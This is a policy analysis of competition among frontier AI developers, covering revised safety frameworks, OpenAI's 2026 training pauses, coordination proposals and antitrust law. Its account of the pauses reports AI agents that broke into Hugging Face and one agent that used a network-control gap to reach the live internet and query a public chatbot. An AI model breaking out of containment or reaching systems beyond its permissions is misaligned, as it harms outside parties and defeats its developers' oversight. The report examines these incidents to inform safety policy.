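Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in April 2025 that nobody should rely on a race to the top. He wanted minimum safety practices to "lift up the floor". Competition may push the average developer to be safer, but a single unsafe developer could still cause a disaster.

Suppose four developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 15%. If three of them copy the best practices and cut their own risk to 1%, the total falls to 6.9%. If a law made the fourth do the same, the total would fall to 3.9%. Without the law, the fourth developer, which competition has not led to improve, accounts for more than half of the remaining risk.

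Karpf doubts that voluntary practices work even at the companies that adopt them. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that government backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. Evaluators who work beside company employees earning five times as much may also apply for jobs at the company.

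Opponents of a legal minimum can reply that companies learn faster than legislators. A law written around today's tests might make developers keep running them after better ones exist, and some would do no more than the law required. A developer that competes on safety can drop a poor method within weeks. This is a good argument for rules that set goals and let companies choose their methods, but a careless developer would still need a reason to choose good methods.

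Anthropic's position is closer to Adler's than the slogan suggests. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. Karpf objects that Anthropic favours rules that give it an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests it already runs. This objection is a reason to check what a proposed rule leaves out, but a rule that benefits Anthropic can also protect the public.

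Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice, but California has required them since January 2026, a little over two years after Anthropic published the first one. By then legislators had several working examples to draw on, and no leading developer could plausibly call the requirement impossible. Customers readily pay for their own safety but have so far paid little for anyone else's, so a race to the top may do more good by showing legislators what is feasible than by winning customers.

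## What have the companies done when safety and speed conflicted?

If competition erodes safety, companies can be expected to weaken their safeguards as rivals catch up with them. In 2023, OpenAI received half of what businesses spent on AI models. By October 2026, its best model was only level with Anthropic's, and Google's was close behind. The companies' behavior over that period is a rough test of the theory.

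The race-to-the-bottom theory gains support if a company relaxed a safeguard because a rival lacked it, or skipped safety work to meet a release date. It loses support if companies held back models while rivals were equally advanced, or were just as careless before they had close rivals. The test is rough because the models also became more dangerous over these years. A company that doubled its containment effort while its models became four times better at escaping would be less safe despite its stronger safeguards.

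### What the companies promised

In its 2023 safety framework, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make known routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI will not release one until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of internal safety leaders recommends what to do, but the company's leadership can reject its advice.

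Both companies have revised these promises. The table draws mainly on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Company | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
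| March 2025 | Anthropic | No more promise to define tests for the next danger level in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion moved out of the framework | The framework now covers only risks that meet five criteria |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The wider risk may have changed |
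| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Promise to pause alone replaced, risk reports and some outside review added | Rivals might carry on, tests were ambiguous and governments were slow |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrower threshold for AI that automates AI research | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration |

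Most of these changes loosened something, but only two of them depend on what rivals do.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause about rivals. It would first confirm that the risk had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

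The last condition limits how far a race could go. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 5. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 6. Even if the rival had the same clause, it could not use it to go below 5, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. Standards would fall further only if another company released a model with even weaker safeguards.

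Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause and to OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for persuasion. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment in any case and that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did the opposite on persuasion, adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. But the February 2025 version also had a clause about rivals, under which Google's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's February 2025 framework depends on rivals less directly. It counts a model as dangerous only if the model would uniquely enable an attack, so a threat that a competitor's model already makes possible may not count.

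Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two of these promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
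|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
| All close competitors can make such an argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
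| Competitors are level and careless | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic's first promise works much like the 2013 model with public capabilities, in which the leading team takes as much care as its lead allows. The second promise resembles the assurance game, in which a company is careful if it expects the others to be. But that promise requires strong evidence about every close competitor, which is hard to get when outsiders can't verify how safe a company's models are. Anthropic makes no firm promise for the case where the theory predicts the most danger.

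A clause in OpenAI's charter would make the company more cautious in response to a rival's progress. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead notes that the charter does not define a safety-conscious project or explain what counts as close, so OpenAI could almost always argue that the clause doesn't apply.

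### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. One of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

Anthropic (2026) gave more weight to other problems in its own announcement. It said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. RAND had described the strictest of its security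 standards, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

A company with no rivals would have faced these problems too, but it could still have kept the original promise by pausing until the safeguards were ready. An open-ended pause was unacceptable because other developers might carry on. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, while careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

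The timing fits this explanation. Anthropic had put its earlier safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in place at what it called reasonable cost. On 10 February 2026, it wrote in its policy log that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the promise two weeks later, before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have been very expensive. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen". It was therefore responding to a race it expected, just as a distrustful player in the assurance game defects because it expects others to.

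Anthropic is still under some restraint. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and in April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The trust that chooses most of its board can request outside reviews of the reports. Outsiders can learn more from these reports than they could under the old policy, but can no longer hold the company to a promise to stop.

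### Warnings at OpenAI

In spring 2026 or earlier, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols in response. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

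OpenAI has since confirmed part of what worried them. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Better monitoring might not have prevented the break-in, but it could have alerted OpenAI before Hugging Face did.

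This is the clearest documented case of a company putting speed ahead of safety, and it happened while Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI in revenue. But a company without competitors would also set release dates and want to meet them. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security company, blames both OpenAI's very fast growth and its focus on beating competitors, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

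Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's weak security habits predate the current race. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees had raised concerns about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In 2026, independent researchers found flaws that let them see employees' messages, internal code and users' chats. The researchers said OpenAI at first dismissed their findings. Fixing such flaws would hardly delay a new model, so competition is a poor explanation for ignoring them.

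OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and acts promptly on flaws researchers report, but accepted that it must improve faster. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. He blames poor security and careless training that left the models prone to dangerous behavior, and thinks other AI companies are little better.

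Former OpenAI employees disagree about how much competition mattered. When Jan Leike resigned as the company's head of alignment in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another safety researcher who left blamed competitors more directly, arguing that even if one lab is responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, and that "this pushes all to speed up". Felstead's article quotes both. A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 blamed OpenAI's leadership instead. According to Tech Brew, it alleged that Sam Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had championed in public. The investigation drew partly on notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor, but also on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

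### Shorter and less frequent tests

The Decoder mentions reports from early 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company was improving its models more often, so it had built automated tests that could keep up, and it used slower expert reviews to check that those tests measured the right things. This change could have made testing faster. Two days of automated testing could reveal more than two weeks of work by hand, so a shorter test is weak evidence of less care unless it also finds fewer problems.

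Anthropic's change to its testing interval is better documented. In 2024 it reported that it had finished its latest tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then doubled the interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed work. The change allowed more thorough tests but also let the company go longer without a full check, although the new policy still required earlier tests if a large increase in effective computing power came first. Anthropic did not mention competitors in its explanation.

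### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then let them resume case by case. It also stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

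Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that four days earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI therefore stopped without assurance that its closest competitor would do the same.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network controls. The gap let the agent reach a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, which it used to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on 1 October.

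Competition doesn't explain this escape. OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening its controls. It admitted that its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. A company that wasn't rushing could have made the same wrong assumption, though more time for testing might have exposed it.

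OpenAI has since changed its practice. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company ran frontier training without live internet access and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear.

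### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, without giving a total. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If OpenAI can't get more chips, monitoring will take one sixth of the computing power that used to go to that work (20 units of every 120), even after the pause ends. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

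The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If OpenAI lost all of that time and a competitor that had been level with it lost none, OpenAI's chance of beating that competitor would fall from 50% to about 48% with the value of κ that Gan fitted. It would fall to about 40% in the much more decisive contest, where κ is 0.5. The true delay is uncertain because the first pause covered only part of OpenAI's work, but the largest training run stopped for longer.

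Rivals gained little that outsiders could measure. In late October OpenAI's best model still matched Anthropic's, and both companies' shares of Ramp's business customers had kept rising, Anthropic's slightly faster. OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing for two months. This could be a delayed effect of the pauses, but lower prices or stronger competing products could also explain it.

The cost was low partly because OpenAI kept selling its existing models. On 29 September, during the second pause, it presented new products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The pause delayed OpenAI's future models.

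OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. It faced public anger and possible lawsuits, and another break-in would have made both worse. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. These pressures came from outside the competition for customers, but they pushed OpenAI to pause, as fear of a disaster would.

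### Models held back or restricted

Delaying a model before it has done any harm is better evidence of restraint than pausing after an attack. The best recent example is OpenAI's Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, so it slowed the release. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and reported that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

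New evidence explains the delay better than any change in competition does. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The company applied the framework when doing so put it at a disadvantage, but it also began rewriting it, since most of the text dated from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical. The rewrite could make the rules stricter or looser, and the first changes to OpenAI's practice have made them stricter.

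The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that OpenAI also decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It is hard to estimate how much OpenAI lost by this, because GPT-6.2 Astra followed within weeks and customers may have missed little.

Anthropic also restricted a model in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations. The company's quarterly revenue still more than doubled between the first and second quarters, even though its strongest model was not on the open market. Restricted release costs a company less than a full delay because the selected customers can still pay, and it gives potential victims time to repair their software. It offers little protection against an accident inside the company.

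These cases weaken the simplest version of the theory, in which competition prevents any company from holding back while its rivals are level with it. They do less to weaken a version in which companies accept delays of a few weeks but not of many months. No leading developer has stopped long enough to find out how many customers it would lose.

### Independent ratings

Outside ratings compare companies' promises more systematically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by SaferAI, assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and who is responsible. It adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, also graded companies, and the highest overall grade it awarded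 was a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The two closest rivals received the best grades, which suggests that close competition alone does not decide how careful companies are. But both also have more safety researchers and face more public attention than most of the others. Ratings can also miss what a company does in practice. OpenAI received its C+ only seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, perhaps while its employees still had unresolved worries about monitoring that a rating of published documents would not have revealed.

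### Competition and other causes

Google, Meta and Anthropic have all reported cases of their models getting into outside systems during tests. A shortage of money can't be the common cause, because Google and Meta make large profits from advertising and Anthropic's finances are much stronger than OpenAI's. The common cause could be competition, since all four companies are racing, or inexperience, since none of them had previously tried to contain models this good at hacking. At Anthropic, the immediate cause was an unintentional misconfiguration.

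The companies' written promises are better evidence of how competition affects them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made some of their precautions depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic replaced its most demanding promise partly because others might not stop. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes how Amodei later asked other developers to slow down too. This is consistent with a company that wants to be careful but fears doing so alone.

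The companies' conduct fits the theory less well. OpenAI set aside warnings to meet a release date, as the theory predicts, but it later stopped work twice while its rivals continued. Some of its worst failures had other causes, including security habits that predate the race and a mistaken belief that its models couldn't reach the internet. So far, competition has weakened companies' promises about future, more dangerous models more clearly than it has weakened their current safeguards.

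## Have the rivals been able to agree on restraint?

A company that is afraid to slow down alone might accept a rule that also binds its rivals. Such a rule would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, which was that careless rivals might carry on. In the second half of 2026, people at the leading developers made four prominent moves towards shared restraint. The table shows what each move commits anyone to do.

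| Date | Move | Who backs it | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" open letter | 1,224 employees | Nothing |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei's three-step plan | Anthropic | Anthropic must admit embedded evaluators |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Five developers and Nvidia | Internal controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on speed |
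| 30 November | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's capability limits | OpenAI | Nothing until developers agree on the limits |

### From an open letter to an accord

In an earlier appeal, in 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how dangerous ones might go wrong.

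Employees of the companies signed the 2026 letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. They wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but neither promised to slow down once the tools existed.

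Amodei's plan goes further, though only one of its three steps is a firm commitment. Anthropic agreed to give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Amodei also wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and he wants their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He expects some coordination between companies to need government support because it is legally difficult.

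Seventeen days later, President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Of the thirteen developers that might reach the frontier, Amazon and the seven Chinese ones did not sign.

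Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint an overseer and a committee of about ten people. The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On the same day, Trump said the government would not support "guardrails". Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought the companies were now "accepting responsibility", Basu reports.

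### Would the accord slow anyone down?

Gan uses the model of three racing labs to assess the accord and finds that it would not slow them. In that model, how much danger each lab accepts to save a month depends on the number of labs, the discount rate, the size of the prize and how much a lead matters. The accord changes none of these, so each lab gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

Audits could still lower the risk by getting labs to do more safety research. The table shows the model's results when every lab devotes more of its computing power to safety.

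| Share for safety research | Share racing labs choose for capability research | Risk of catastrophe when racing | Risk under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

Five times as much safety research cuts the racing risk by 21 points, while a common rule on speed cuts it by 69 points with no extra safety research. Safety research achieves less because it reduces the danger added by each month the labs save, so they race faster. They also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% gain in productivity would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed, but because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

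In the model, a voluntary speed limit does little if only one lab keeps it, because its rivals slow down only partly. If one lab slows to the common rule's pace, the risk falls only 27% as much as it would if all three labs did. Milder limits show a similar pattern. If one lab limits capability research to 5% of its computing power, the risk is 65%, compared with 40% if all three do.

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed for the whole race and doesn't react to news about how careful its rivals are. Audits might help more in an assurance game, where each company is willing to be careful if it trusts the others to be. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so rivals may never see the evidence they would need to trust each other.

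### A limit needs a measure

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

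Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The limits would rise over time, so they might eventually permit any level of capability. They could still delay a dangerous model, but only if developers had to wait for safeguards that worked and agreed on how to measure capability.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a measure a few days earlier, as reported in Kahn (2026), *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a text, and perplexity measures how unsure it is of its predictions. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.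 Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Loss helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But it does not reflect what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. The table, from figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), shows how much this omission can matter.

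| OpenAI model | Approximate loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that developers could change their loss figures by adjusting how they train and test models. A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Developers can't compare their loss figures directly, because each calculates loss with its own code.

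Kaplan would rather combine measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last of these is hard to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Limits on computing power

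A rule could instead limit what developers do with their chips. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring them to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would then be paying for research its competitors could also use, so regulators would not need to judge whether each project was really about safety.

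In Gan's model, limiting all three labs to 5% of their computing power for capabilities research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, even without extra safety research. But the AI Futures Project expects the published safety work to improve capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would. At the resulting 10%, the risk in Gan's model is 52%. The larger share for safety research would lower both the 40% and the 52%.

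Companies would look for loopholes. A company could sell access to its model to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data, and then buy the data. The computing power used would count as serving customers, even though it helped build the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) considers how to stop companies from relabelling their work. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, but then companies could not use their remaining chips for safety. Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower definition that still leans towards counting harmless work as capability work, because they think missing real capability work is worse.

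The AI Futures Project would ideally limit each company's risk directly, at perhaps 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company could then move faster by making its models safer. However, the estimates would be partly subjective, and companies would press the assessors to lower them. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a rule that applied the same percentages to everyone.

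### Cheating and penalties

A developer that keeps its promise to slow down has to worry that a rival won't. If every company slows down equally, none loses its place, but a company that secretly speeds up improves its odds of winning the race.

A fine deters cheating only if it exceeds the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If the prize is $500 billion and we use Gan's value for how much a lead counts, a month's head start is worth about $9 billion to either of two evenly matched companies. If regulators catch half of all breaches, the fine must exceed $18 billion to deter cheating. New York's AI safety law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and the White House accord has no fine.

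Better detection would allow smaller fines. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has released its own figures and plans to let embedded evaluators check them. If rivals published comparable figures, they could more easily notice when one of them sped up, though a company could still hide work from its evaluators.

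### What antitrust law allows

Even companies that trusted one another would have to consider the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without hearing a justification. A joint pause in AI development risks this harsher treatment because it is an agreement among competitors to produce less.

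The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead analyses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and the others stop work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger.

| How developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
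| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts the others |
| All sign a formal agreement | High, because a court may condemn it without considering safety |

A joint pause needs commitments, notification, verification and penalties to work, and all of these help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 avoided this problem because the company acted alone. Pachocki's proposal may also be easier to defend than a formal pact because each developer would adopt the limits individually, though any developer could then abandon them.

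Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. When a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on "the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the potential harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. Few companies would want to be the test case, because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. If a pause cost customers $1 billion, the companies could have to pay $3 billion.

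Other kinds of cooperation carry less risk but may still worry lawyers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, sharing reports of incidents and safety methods, pooling computing power, building models together for safety tests, and setting technical standards. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain the limit, though companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from a competitor. Gan cites a law firm's view that even the regular meetings promised in the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

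Felstead proposes several remedies, including a narrow amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to cover temporary pauses tied to a specific danger. The Act protects some joint research from being automatically ruled illegal and from triple damages, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. That would help companies share incident reports and safety methods, but it wouldn't help them agree to a pause.

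Federal agencies could act without Congress. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into the subject. New guidelines could explain when a safety agreement is acceptable. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. Neither option would fully protect them, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

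The cleanest remedy is a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies because a badly drafted one could protect ordinary collusion.

### Trapped, or protecting their position?

Companies that ask for common limits may dislike the race but feel unable to leave it. The letter's signatories describe their position this way, and some senior researchers say much the same. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so.

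Critics reply that the industry is asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief sees merit in this objection (*The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. OpenAI's pauses also count against the claim that no company can slow down alone, at least when the slowdown lasts only a few weeks.

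A less charitable view is that the companies want rules that protect their position. Karpf thinks Anthropic favours rules that give it an advantage, and expects it to revise Amodei's proposals if they get in its way. Past lobbying gives some support to this suspicion. The AI Now Institute recounts that in 2024 Anthropic first opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety tests, then offered only hedged support. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised OpenAI executives for leading lobbying efforts through Leading the Future, a political committee that favours industry-friendly policies, though he thought OpenAI's policy proposals of April 2026 were a real improvement on its earlier ones (Fortune, 2026).

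Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the letter. Employees of several competing companies signed it, and one rule can't easily protect each company from the others. The signers might share an interest in keeping newcomers out, but a slowdown would also threaten the growth that makes their companies so valuable.

Whether a limit favours the leader depends on its design. In November, Anthropic's best model scored 174 on Epoch AI's index and Google's scored 166. A ceiling of 174 would let Google catch up. If every company could improve by only one point a month, Google would stay eight points behind. A company's support for pacing in general therefore reveals little about its motives, much less than its support for a rule that would end its lead.

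The companies' actions are better evidence than their proposals. Anthropic's offer to pause requires no sacrifice until someone can verify that its rivals have stopped, and the White House accord adds little to what the companies were already doing. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's decision to give up its veto over METR's reports were real sacrifices. Both companies therefore seem willing to accept some restraint, but neither has yet agreed to a binding limit that could make it fall behind in the race.

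### The bills before Congress

A federal law could bind every American developer, punish cheating and remove most of the antitrust risk. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, but none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

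| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

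The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model, because it could limit speed. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could delay a release, but it would do less about accidents during a company's own tests, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project argues that it would still slow them, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The effect would be smaller if Chinese developers depend less on American models than many Americans assume.

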